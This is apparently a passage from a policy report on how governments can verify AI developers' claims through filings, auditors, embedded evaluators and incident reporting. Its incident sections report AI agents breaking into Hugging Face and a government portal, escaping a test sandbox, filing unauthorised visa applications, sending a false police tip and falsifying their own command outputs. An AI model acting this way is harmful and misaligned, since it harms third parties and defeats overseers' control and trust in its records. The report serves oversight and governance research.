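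China's economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a national AI law, according to Merits & Tree. The law would close the largest gap in the current procedure if it covered models used only inside companies.

### Is this stronger than Western verification?

There is a good case that China is better placed than the United States or the EU to check what AI companies declare. A Chinese company must undergo the assessment to launch lawfully, whereas CAISI's tests in the United States are voluntary. Chinese officials examine the service before the public can use it. The Measures also let them inspect a provider and make it explain its training data without first suspecting a breach. The EU's AI Office can demand information, and even model weights, but it does not approve models before release. China also has jurisdiction over the headquarters and staff of its leading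 developers, so they cannot avoid its rules by leaving the market.

The argument against relying on the filing abroad is that it was designed mainly to control what AI services tell the Chinese public. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements as increasingly part of the design of the country's AI systems. Officials may be able to establish very reliably that a chatbot won't criticise the Communist Party, but the US government doesn't need that assurance. It would learn more about Chinese models' hacking ability from the tests that CAISI and AISI run on published weights than from the whole list of 1,245 services.

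The case against is more persuasive for the facts at issue here. China's procedure gives the state more control over companies than any Western government has, but most of the evidence it produces is about content and data. Officials may know more about compute and training runs than the public rules require, because they can inspect companies and have other channels to them, but foreign governments cannot see whether they use that access. Article 19 also obliges inspectors to keep companies' commercial secrets, so Beijing might need a new legal basis to pass detailed findings to Washington.

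Beijing could add dangerous-capability tests to the filing without creating a new system. TC260 and the national standards bodies took about 14 months to turn the February 2024 document into a national standard, and the local offices already deal with every company that wants to launch. Finding enough people who can run the tests would be harder. With more than 60 filings a month, officials would have to limit the tests to a small number of models. They might, for example, select models using the two-trillion-parameter threshold in the export draft.

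## Private auditors acting for governments

A government that lacks the staff to check AI companies itself can let private auditors do it. Many countries already check cars this way. The state sets safety standards, licenses garages to inspect cars, and relies on their certificates. For AI, the state would set a standard, such as a list of tests for hacking ability, and accredit auditors who can apply it. An accredited auditor would examine a company's models and records and report to the state, which could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor who did the job badly.

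A weakness at any of these stages would reduce what the government could vouch for. If the auditor reports only to the company, the government still knows only what the company tells it. If the company can replace an auditor who finds problems, the auditor has a reason to overlook them.

No American scheme yet has every part of this arrangement.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor may see | Whom the auditor tells | Who can remove the auditor |
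|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | SB 813 grants no right of access | The company | The state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company | Everything reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | The company, which sends the state a redacted copy | The company |
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | The company |
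| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what its own risk staff see, with three exceptions | The public, after limited redactions | Anthropic |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Material relevant to agreed questions | The public, after redactions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Unclear | Unclear | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if a grave risk is imminent | Unclear |

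### California and Illinois

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an *independent verification organisation*, an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will have to show their qualifications and the tests they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for example over false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

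Each verifier will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report covering only its own methods, funding and governance, and does not have to tell the state what it found at any company. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, though an audit could help them in court if someone sued them over harm from a model. The law also makes clear that the state is not endorsing any AI system. Washington would therefore be overstating California's position if it told Beijing that a "California-accredited" auditor had approved a model.

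AB 1405 requires anyone offering certain kinds of AI audit to join a public registry from January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid financial or employment ties that could compromise them, and the public can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on negotiating for a job during the audit.

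In 2025, California lawmakers considered adding an annual audit requirement to SB 53, the state's disclosure law, starting in 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final version of SB 53 did not require audits, so although California has arranged to license auditors, no frontier developer has to hire one.

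Illinois made audits compulsory but apparently did not create a licence for auditors. From January 2028, its law, SB 315, requires developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53 to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, but the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor might then have no evidence to give an official who later asked what a finding was based on.

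The company then publishes a redacted report and sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It decides what to remove to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The company must keep that version while it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

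Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole law, while DLA Piper describes it as covering only the section on the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Either way, the auditor mainly checks whether the company does what it has promised. If the framework promises that each new model will get 20 attempts to break into a simulated power grid, the auditor could confirm that the company ran 20 attempts without having to judge whether 20 were enough to rule out that the model failed by chance.

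Cooley (2026), another law firm, warns clients that audit reports could lead regulators to weaknesses and become evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to consider how legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret, applies to the audit. Companies that follow this advice may share less with the auditor or put less in writing.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and set up a committee of independent directors to oversee these measures. The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases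 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

A company can therefore keep its promise without letting the auditor measure what its models can do. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the signatories have not promised to pass the reports on to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. According to ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank, a ten-person oversight committee was under consideration at the start of October. Without such a body, six companies could each hire an auditor who used a different standard, and the White House would have no report to vouch for.

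### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that measures models' time horizons, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

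The ban on architecture covers the number of weights the model uses for each token. Without that number, METR could not estimate a training run's operations from the amount of training data and would have to use the chips and the length of the run instead.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Most other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

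On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

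Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### What auditors have checked so far

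Evaluators have concentrated on how models behave and how well companies control them. METR has carried out several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's own models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio published a pilot review of one Risk Report and is now reviewing the next one's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Apollo has tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals). METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a website that hosts AI models.

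The new work at OpenAI follows the same pattern. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

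None of these projects aims to check how many chips a company has or how many operations it used to train a model, though evaluators may be well placed to do so. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's run, and with a little more access it could probably confirm a declared figure for training compute, if OpenAI agreed. Anthropic counts compute and training information among the things it cannot publish for commercial reasons, but an auditor could confirm such a figure to a government without making it public.

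A New York bill comes closest to this idea. Under the text Smith Moses has published, an outside verifier would see unredacted versions of a developer's published documents and report whether the developer's statements to government bodies about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The audit would therefore check declarations, though not those about compute.

Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft federal bill that would let the government get information directly from auditors. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report any imminent risk of a listed catastrophe to the department within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of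 mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which might include Illinois's audit requirement.

The 72-hour rule would not require an evaluator to report that a company had declared twice the training compute it used, because a false figure is not an imminent catastrophe. The government would need to impose a separate duty to report false declarations. One of the competing proposals in Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee verifiers, according to DLA Piper.

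### What happened when factories chose their auditors

Where the rules are settled, every scheme in the table lets the company choose its auditor. The best evidence of what this can do comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator required them to hire private firms to audit their pollution every year. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

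The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 factories and kept the existing audit system for 240. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

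Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust in the smoke), when 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories responded with a modest cut in pollution of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so incompetence alone does not explain the old system's failures.

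The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. But it suggests that the independence rules in California and Illinois are too weak. Both states forbid companies to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but a company can still put pressure on an auditor if it can hire a different one next year. Illinois could remove this pressure fairly easily. It already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, and it could raise those fees, pay the auditors itself and decide which companies each one audits.

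Repeat measurements would also work for AI, at least for tests of what a model can do. A chimney's emissions vary from day to day, but a saved copy of a model's weights stays the same, so an institute such as AISI or CAISI could rerun an auditor's tests on the same model. The institute would have to test harder than the auditor did, because a model that failed when given too few attempts would probably fail again with equally few, making a poor audit look sound.

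Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Engineers can remeasure a factory's particulate emissions, but they can't remeasure whether a company's managers take safety seriously, which an AI auditor may have to judge. There are also far fewer AI companies. With hundreds of factories, the regulator could recheck a sample and still spot suspicious patterns, such as readings that cluster just below the limit. If only six developers had an annual audit and the state rechecked one audit in five, it would recheck about one a year, so it would do better to recheck part of every audit.

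AI evaluators may resist pressure better than Gujarat's auditors did. METR is a non-profit whose influence depends on its reputation for candour, and Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But evaluators can depend on a company in other ways. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR's analysis used a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. At AISI's price of about $85 for a full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6, $400,000 would buy about 4,700 attempts. A state that wanted auditors to investigate incidents as well as test models would need a much larger budget than for testing alone.

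According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Given that interest, a government should not treat Goodfire as an independent check on OpenAI, however good its work.

### Speed and staff

The main argument for private auditors is that they can start sooner and get more access than officials. METR's team was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, while California has given itself until 2028 to decide who is qualified to audit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors can see model checkpoints, source code and training data where their work requires it. NIST's public description of CAISI's agreements does not mention access to training data or weights.

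There is a good argument for using private evaluators now, but their access depends on agreements with the companies, and those agreements can end. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners, however, work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose or remove them.

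Private auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois rules to limit the pool considerably, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the Anthropic team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. Six people could still check a narrow declaration, such as the size of one training run, much more thoroughly than they could a whole company.

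Security clearances further reduce the number of eligible auditors. The government's hacking tests under the June executive order are classified, so an auditor without clearance could not use them or see how a model scored. Sponsoring clearances for a few dozen evaluators would help, but cleared auditors would have to leave much of what they learned out of their reports.

### Would a foreign government accept the report?

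In shipping, many countries let private classification societies inspect ships that fly their flag and issue safety certificates on their behalf. Foreign ports, including American and Chinese ones, normally accept these certificates, but port officials can board a ship and check for themselves if they doubt one. Chinese officials cannot do the same with a closed model on an American server, so they would have to rely much more on the auditor.

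Chinese officials would have reason to doubt a report from METR or Apollo on an American model, because the company invited the auditor, chose what to show it and can redact the findings. In Illinois, companies may redact findings to protect American national security. American officials would be at least as suspicious of a Chinese report. Under China's national standard, a company can hire an outside assessor before filing, but an assessor in China would find it risky to contradict the government in public.

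A private auditor's report could sometimes be more useful to Beijing than an official message that a model had passed the White House's secret review. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo plans to publish two reports on OpenAI, including Apollo's methods and the questions it could not assess, and it insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Chinese experts could judge the strength of that evidence for themselves and see where OpenAI had withheld information.

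The Gujarat trial suggests how to make such reports more convincing. The two governments could agree on a list of auditors, and the government receiving a declaration could pick one at random. A joint fund could pay the auditor, and a second auditor from the list could repeat some of the tests. The auditor could read the company's documents on its premises and take away only the audit's conclusion, much as Illinois allows.

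For American models, Washington would have to admit auditors whom Beijing was willing to trust, and some of them would probably not be American. In September, Washington was reluctant to give even Britain's AISI early access to new models.

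## How governments learned of the AI incidents of 2026

Inspectors, testers and auditors look for particular facts at times they have chosen, but much of what a rival would want to know happens without warning. During 2026, AI models that American companies were testing repeatedly acted on outside computers, including some that belonged to governments. These incidents show roughly how quickly officials learn of something that no company has declared.

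Wherever the public record shows how officials found out, the news came from a company.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed | When the government learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model files a visa application with the US State Department | May | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October | 130 to 160 days |
| Incident during a Google test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents gain access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 10 September | 84 days |
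| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July (the intrusion); by 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Up to 5 days; up to 10 days |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October | About 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's model files 19 more visa applications | August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |

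Reports differ on some of these dates. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a State Department official said Anthropic's agents submitted one of the 20 visa applications in May and 19 in August. MeriTalk (2026) wrote only that they were submitted between May and August, which suggests they were spread over those months. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* adds that Anthropic told the department on a Thursday, which was 8 October, the day before the company published its own account.

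Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months. The period from 18 July to early October is about eleven weeks, and two months is closer to the time Anthropic took to notice the tip.

The Google incident is the hardest to put a date on. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, so at least seven weeks passed before Google's incident became public. Google may have told a government privately before then.

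### What officials noticed for themselves

The State Department had the evidence in its own systems. The applications came through a public form, and the department processed none of them because they were incomplete. An incomplete form looks much the same whether a person or a model abandoned it. The Philadelphia police also had the false tip about a homicide, but they learned that a model had written it only when Anthropic told them.

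On 27 May, Australia's Home Affairs department warned all 104 agencies of a certain class that frontier AI was shortening the time they had to fix weaknesses, according to ASPI. Three weeks later, OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal. The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened, when OpenAI reported it. The company has apologised for both the access and the late notice.

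Hugging Face did much better than any of the three governments. It noticed the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible, and publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

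American officials could read about a serious attack on 16 July, but for four more days neither company could have told them who was behind it. If the target had been Chinese, Washington would probably have been unable to tell Beijing who was responsible during that time, even if the incident channel that the two countries have since agreed to set up had already existed.

### Where the time went

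The delay in each case consists of the time a company takes to notice what its model did and the time it then takes to tell someone. For Anthropic's incidents, most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. Anthropic found the visa applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, one to two and a half weeks later. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by at most two weeks, and the delay for the May application was at least 130 days.

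Companies have found several incidents only by reviewing old records. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic checked about 141,000 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three companies. Neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

A government inspector would have been very unlikely to find these intrusions by reading runs at random. If each intrusion came from a single run, an inspector who read 300 runs would have had a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing any of them, and would have had to read about 89,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Software can read that many records, but only if the company keeps them all and the inspector is allowed to search them.

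Noticing odd behaviour is also not enough if nobody understands what it means. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw the company's models communicating without authorisation but did not escalate the matter. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, raised this in a follow-up letter to Anthropic and pressed the company for its rules on when staff must report an incident to executives, the people affected and the government.

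### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Redwood is a non-profit that studies ways of keeping AI systems under control. The groups agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. According to the full report, METR (2026), OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides settled on seven questions. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

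The investigators' evidence came from OpenAI. The company gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. At first it provided only about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It added 1,196 more, with some overlap, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data.

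The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further records. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

They did find ways to test the records against each other. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated from this that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also agreed with Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off, which is particularly useful because OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's evidence.

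Several things remained beyond their reach:

- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction but could not prove the claim.
- OpenAI had reset the system that held the message board on 6 July, erasing earlier messages. The investigators had only its word that no critical step took place between 26 June and that date.
- In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the output of some of their own commands. The cases the investigators found were obvious small experiments, but subtler ones might have escaped them.
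- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the machines to alter messages, though METR considers it unlikely that they did so to any important extent.

Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which was another weakness. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Sol had also carried out about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

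The investigation's terms did not cover other questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but the investigators had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI's post on the incident says that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate what the models had done on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's (OpenAI, 2026).

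An American official who wanted to assure Beijing that the attack was an accident could find support in this investigation. The agents had been instructed to attack only an assigned target in a test, and in their written reasoning they most often said they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored. But a Chinese official could reply that OpenAI had chosen the dates and provided nearly all the records. The investigation also took four weeks from agreement to publication, and an incident channel would need an answer much sooner.

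### New duties to report

The visa applications prompted the first response from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up on 4 October. Around 9 October its leaders said that companies had a national security obligation to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. They demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and those affected. The Polish station RMF24 and UA.News noted that the statement included no penalty for companies that stay silent and no way to check compliance.

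The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. It also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk.

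The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. If the period began on 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Stan counts from 15 October, when the group's charter was adopted, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as a case where an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The guidance also sets up reporting channels that cover near misses, and it recommends that companies keep logs that are hard to tamper with, which would have resolved some of the investigators' doubts in the Hugging Face case.

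This definition is broader than the one in California's disclosure law. KQED explains that the state requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, though the company told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

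Two later steps in Washington have not added a penalty. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force that will be its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force and develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful uses of AI. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that in early December the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to set up internal monitoring teams by the end of the year. If those teams catch incidents as they happen, they may shorten delays more than a reporting deadline would.

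Australia plans a law requiring AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. At the start of October, ministers hoped to introduce the law before the end of the year, according to ASPI. Reporting to both would help in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim is a private company and may not tell the government. OpenAI has also promised an Australian task force to recommend better ways of reporting incidents.

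Any such duty will discourage some of the candour it is meant to produce. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed and when engineers knew helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but is just as useful to someone suing the company. As with audits, a company that fears a lawsuit may write less down and investigate less thoroughly. Legislators could limit the use of reports in court, but people harmed by a model would then find it harder to prove their case.

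### What the record leaves out

These incidents are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies. Most are known because OpenAI or Anthropic chose to disclose them, and a company that discloses more will look worse than one that says nothing. In late July, neither Meta, xAI nor any Chinese developer had disclosed a similar event. KQED noted that this does not mean none had occurred, and Google, which was also silent at the time, is an example.

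For more than a month, the American and Australian authorities missed incidents that touched their own systems. These should be the easiest incidents for a government to notice, because it has the server logs and employs the people who handle the forms. The authorities would probably do worse at noticing an agent that strayed only within its developer's network, or an incident whose victim preferred to keep quiet.

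The record may also leave out governments' successes. An agency that spotted an AI agent on its website and blocked it within minutes might never mention it, and intelligence services have good reason to hide what they can detect. The incidents at government bodies were minor as far as anyone has disclosed, and the visa applications did no damage that would have made officials look for a cause. Officials would hear within hours about an attack that closed a hospital, but they might still need the developer to tell them that its model was responsible.

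## Degrees of assurance a government can state

When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they read records that OpenAI gave them, for a period that OpenAI chose. If an American official had told Beijing in August 2026 that outside investigators had "verified" OpenAI's account of the attack, a Chinese official might have thought they had searched OpenAI's servers. A listener can't tell from the word "verified" what the investigators looked at or how likely they were to notice a lie.

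Nuclear inspectors state finer degrees of assurance. In 2024, 137 states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the wider access that helps it look for undeclared material. For 75 of them, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 61 others, it vouched only for declared material because it was still looking for anything undeclared. The agency can also decline to vouch. According to a June 2026 EU statement, it was unable to reach any conclusion in 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

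### Five grounds for a statement

A government could grade its statements about AI companies by the evidence behind them. From weakest to strongest:

| Basis | What officials did | Honest wording | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed claim | Asked the company and passed on its answer | "The company reports that..." | Any part of the answer |
| Document review | Read the company's records and compared them with outside ones | "We reviewed these records and saw nothing that contradicts..." | Forged or missing records |
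| Tests or samples | Tested the model through an account, or checked records picked at random | "In this many tests, we found..." | Anything outside the sample, or a test that was too easy |
| Full access | Counted chips on site, examined the weights and repeated part of the computation | "In our opinion, within these margins..." | Sites or models that nobody declared |
| Reproducible result | Gave the other state the means to repeat the check | "You can repeat this check as follows..." | The blind spots of the check itself |

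A statement can reach a higher degree of assurance without passing through every lower one. Chinese experts can download an open-weight model and repeat a public test on it, even if no official has ever visited its developer. For that test alone, they would then depend very little on the government's word.

### How auditors grade their confidence

Accountants have a similar scale with two degrees of assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the national edition of an international standard for checking company statements other than past financial accounts. To give *reasonable assurance*, auditors must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. They can then give a positive opinion, such as that a company "has complied, in all material respects" with a law. For *limited assurance*, they accept a higher risk, examine fewer items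 and may rely more on asking the company's staff. They write only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

A document review would support limited assurance at best, while full access could support reasonable assurance. Sampling might support either, depending on the sample's size and how freely officials chose it. A relayed claim supports neither, because under the standard a company's written assurances are not sufficient evidence on their own. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the standard, also uses the two degrees in its newer rules for sustainability reports, as its *ISSA 5000 Extracts for Limited Assurance and Reasonable Assurance Engagements* show.

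Some of the auditors' rules would suit diplomatic messages. Auditors do not usually put a number on their level of assurance, so they have to summarise what they did. Under ISAE 3000, this summary is normally more detailed for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. A government following the same practice would explain its checks in more detail when it had checked less. Auditors are also not allowed to give a conclusion orally unless a written report is readily available. Bessent, however, described the Shenzhen agreement on military AI on television when no text had been published.

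The standard also allows separate conclusions about different parts of a statement. A government could give reasonable assurance about the number of chips a company has and limited assurance about what the company did with them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale specifically for AI developers. It has four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | Would auditors find an undisclosed training run? | Feasible when? (estimate of January 2026) |
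|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, some internal information | No | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; samples of logs, records of chip use, staff interviews | No | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data, full accounting of chip use | Yes, if it was large and the accounting was adequate | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
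| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the chips themselves | Yes, even a relatively small one | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues think checking an agreement between the United States and China may ultimately require AAL-4.

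The date given for AAL-3 now looks optimistic, because that level requires auditors to have access to everything and to be paid by someone other than the company. METR's arrangement at Anthropic gives the most access so far but still excludes the models' architecture, and OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may interview.

The AALs grade audits of a company's safety practices, so no level covers a government that merely passes on a claim. The levels also do not require that a foreign state be able to repeat the result.

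### One declaration, five statements

A government that wants to declare that "no company under our jurisdiction trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP this quarter" should first make the wording more precise. If a company spent 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations on a model in December and the same again in January, the government might make the declaration in both quarters even though the model had passed the threshold. The phrase "under our jurisdiction" also leaves unclear whether chips rented abroad count. A better version would cover any training between 1 October and 31 December that took a model's total above 10²⁶ operations, wherever the company did it. The claim would still cover three months, and according to the auditing standard, assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a single moment.

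The threshold is also low for the largest sites. Colossus 2, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would pass it in about 32 hours, or 1.5 per cent of a 90-day quarter. Assume the country's largest company has a site this powerful and says it spent the whole quarter serving customers.

If officials only asked the companies, the government could sign this: "The nine companies we asked have told us in writing that they did no such training. We have not checked their answers." The statement would be true even if all nine had lied, or if a tenth company that nobody asked had trained such a model.

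Officials could also read the companies' chip-use records and compare them with electricity and cloud bills. The government could then sign a statement saying, "We reviewed these records and found nothing to suggest that such training took place." But a company might have recorded a training run as customer traffic, and officials might not be able to tell the difference from an electricity bill.

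In a country with little computing power, documents could be almost enough. If its companies had fewer than 2,500 chips of the kind in Colossus 2, they could not carry out 10²⁶ operations in a quarter even by running them at full speed. The government would need reliable sales and cloud records, including for chips abroad, but it would not need to know what the chips were doing.

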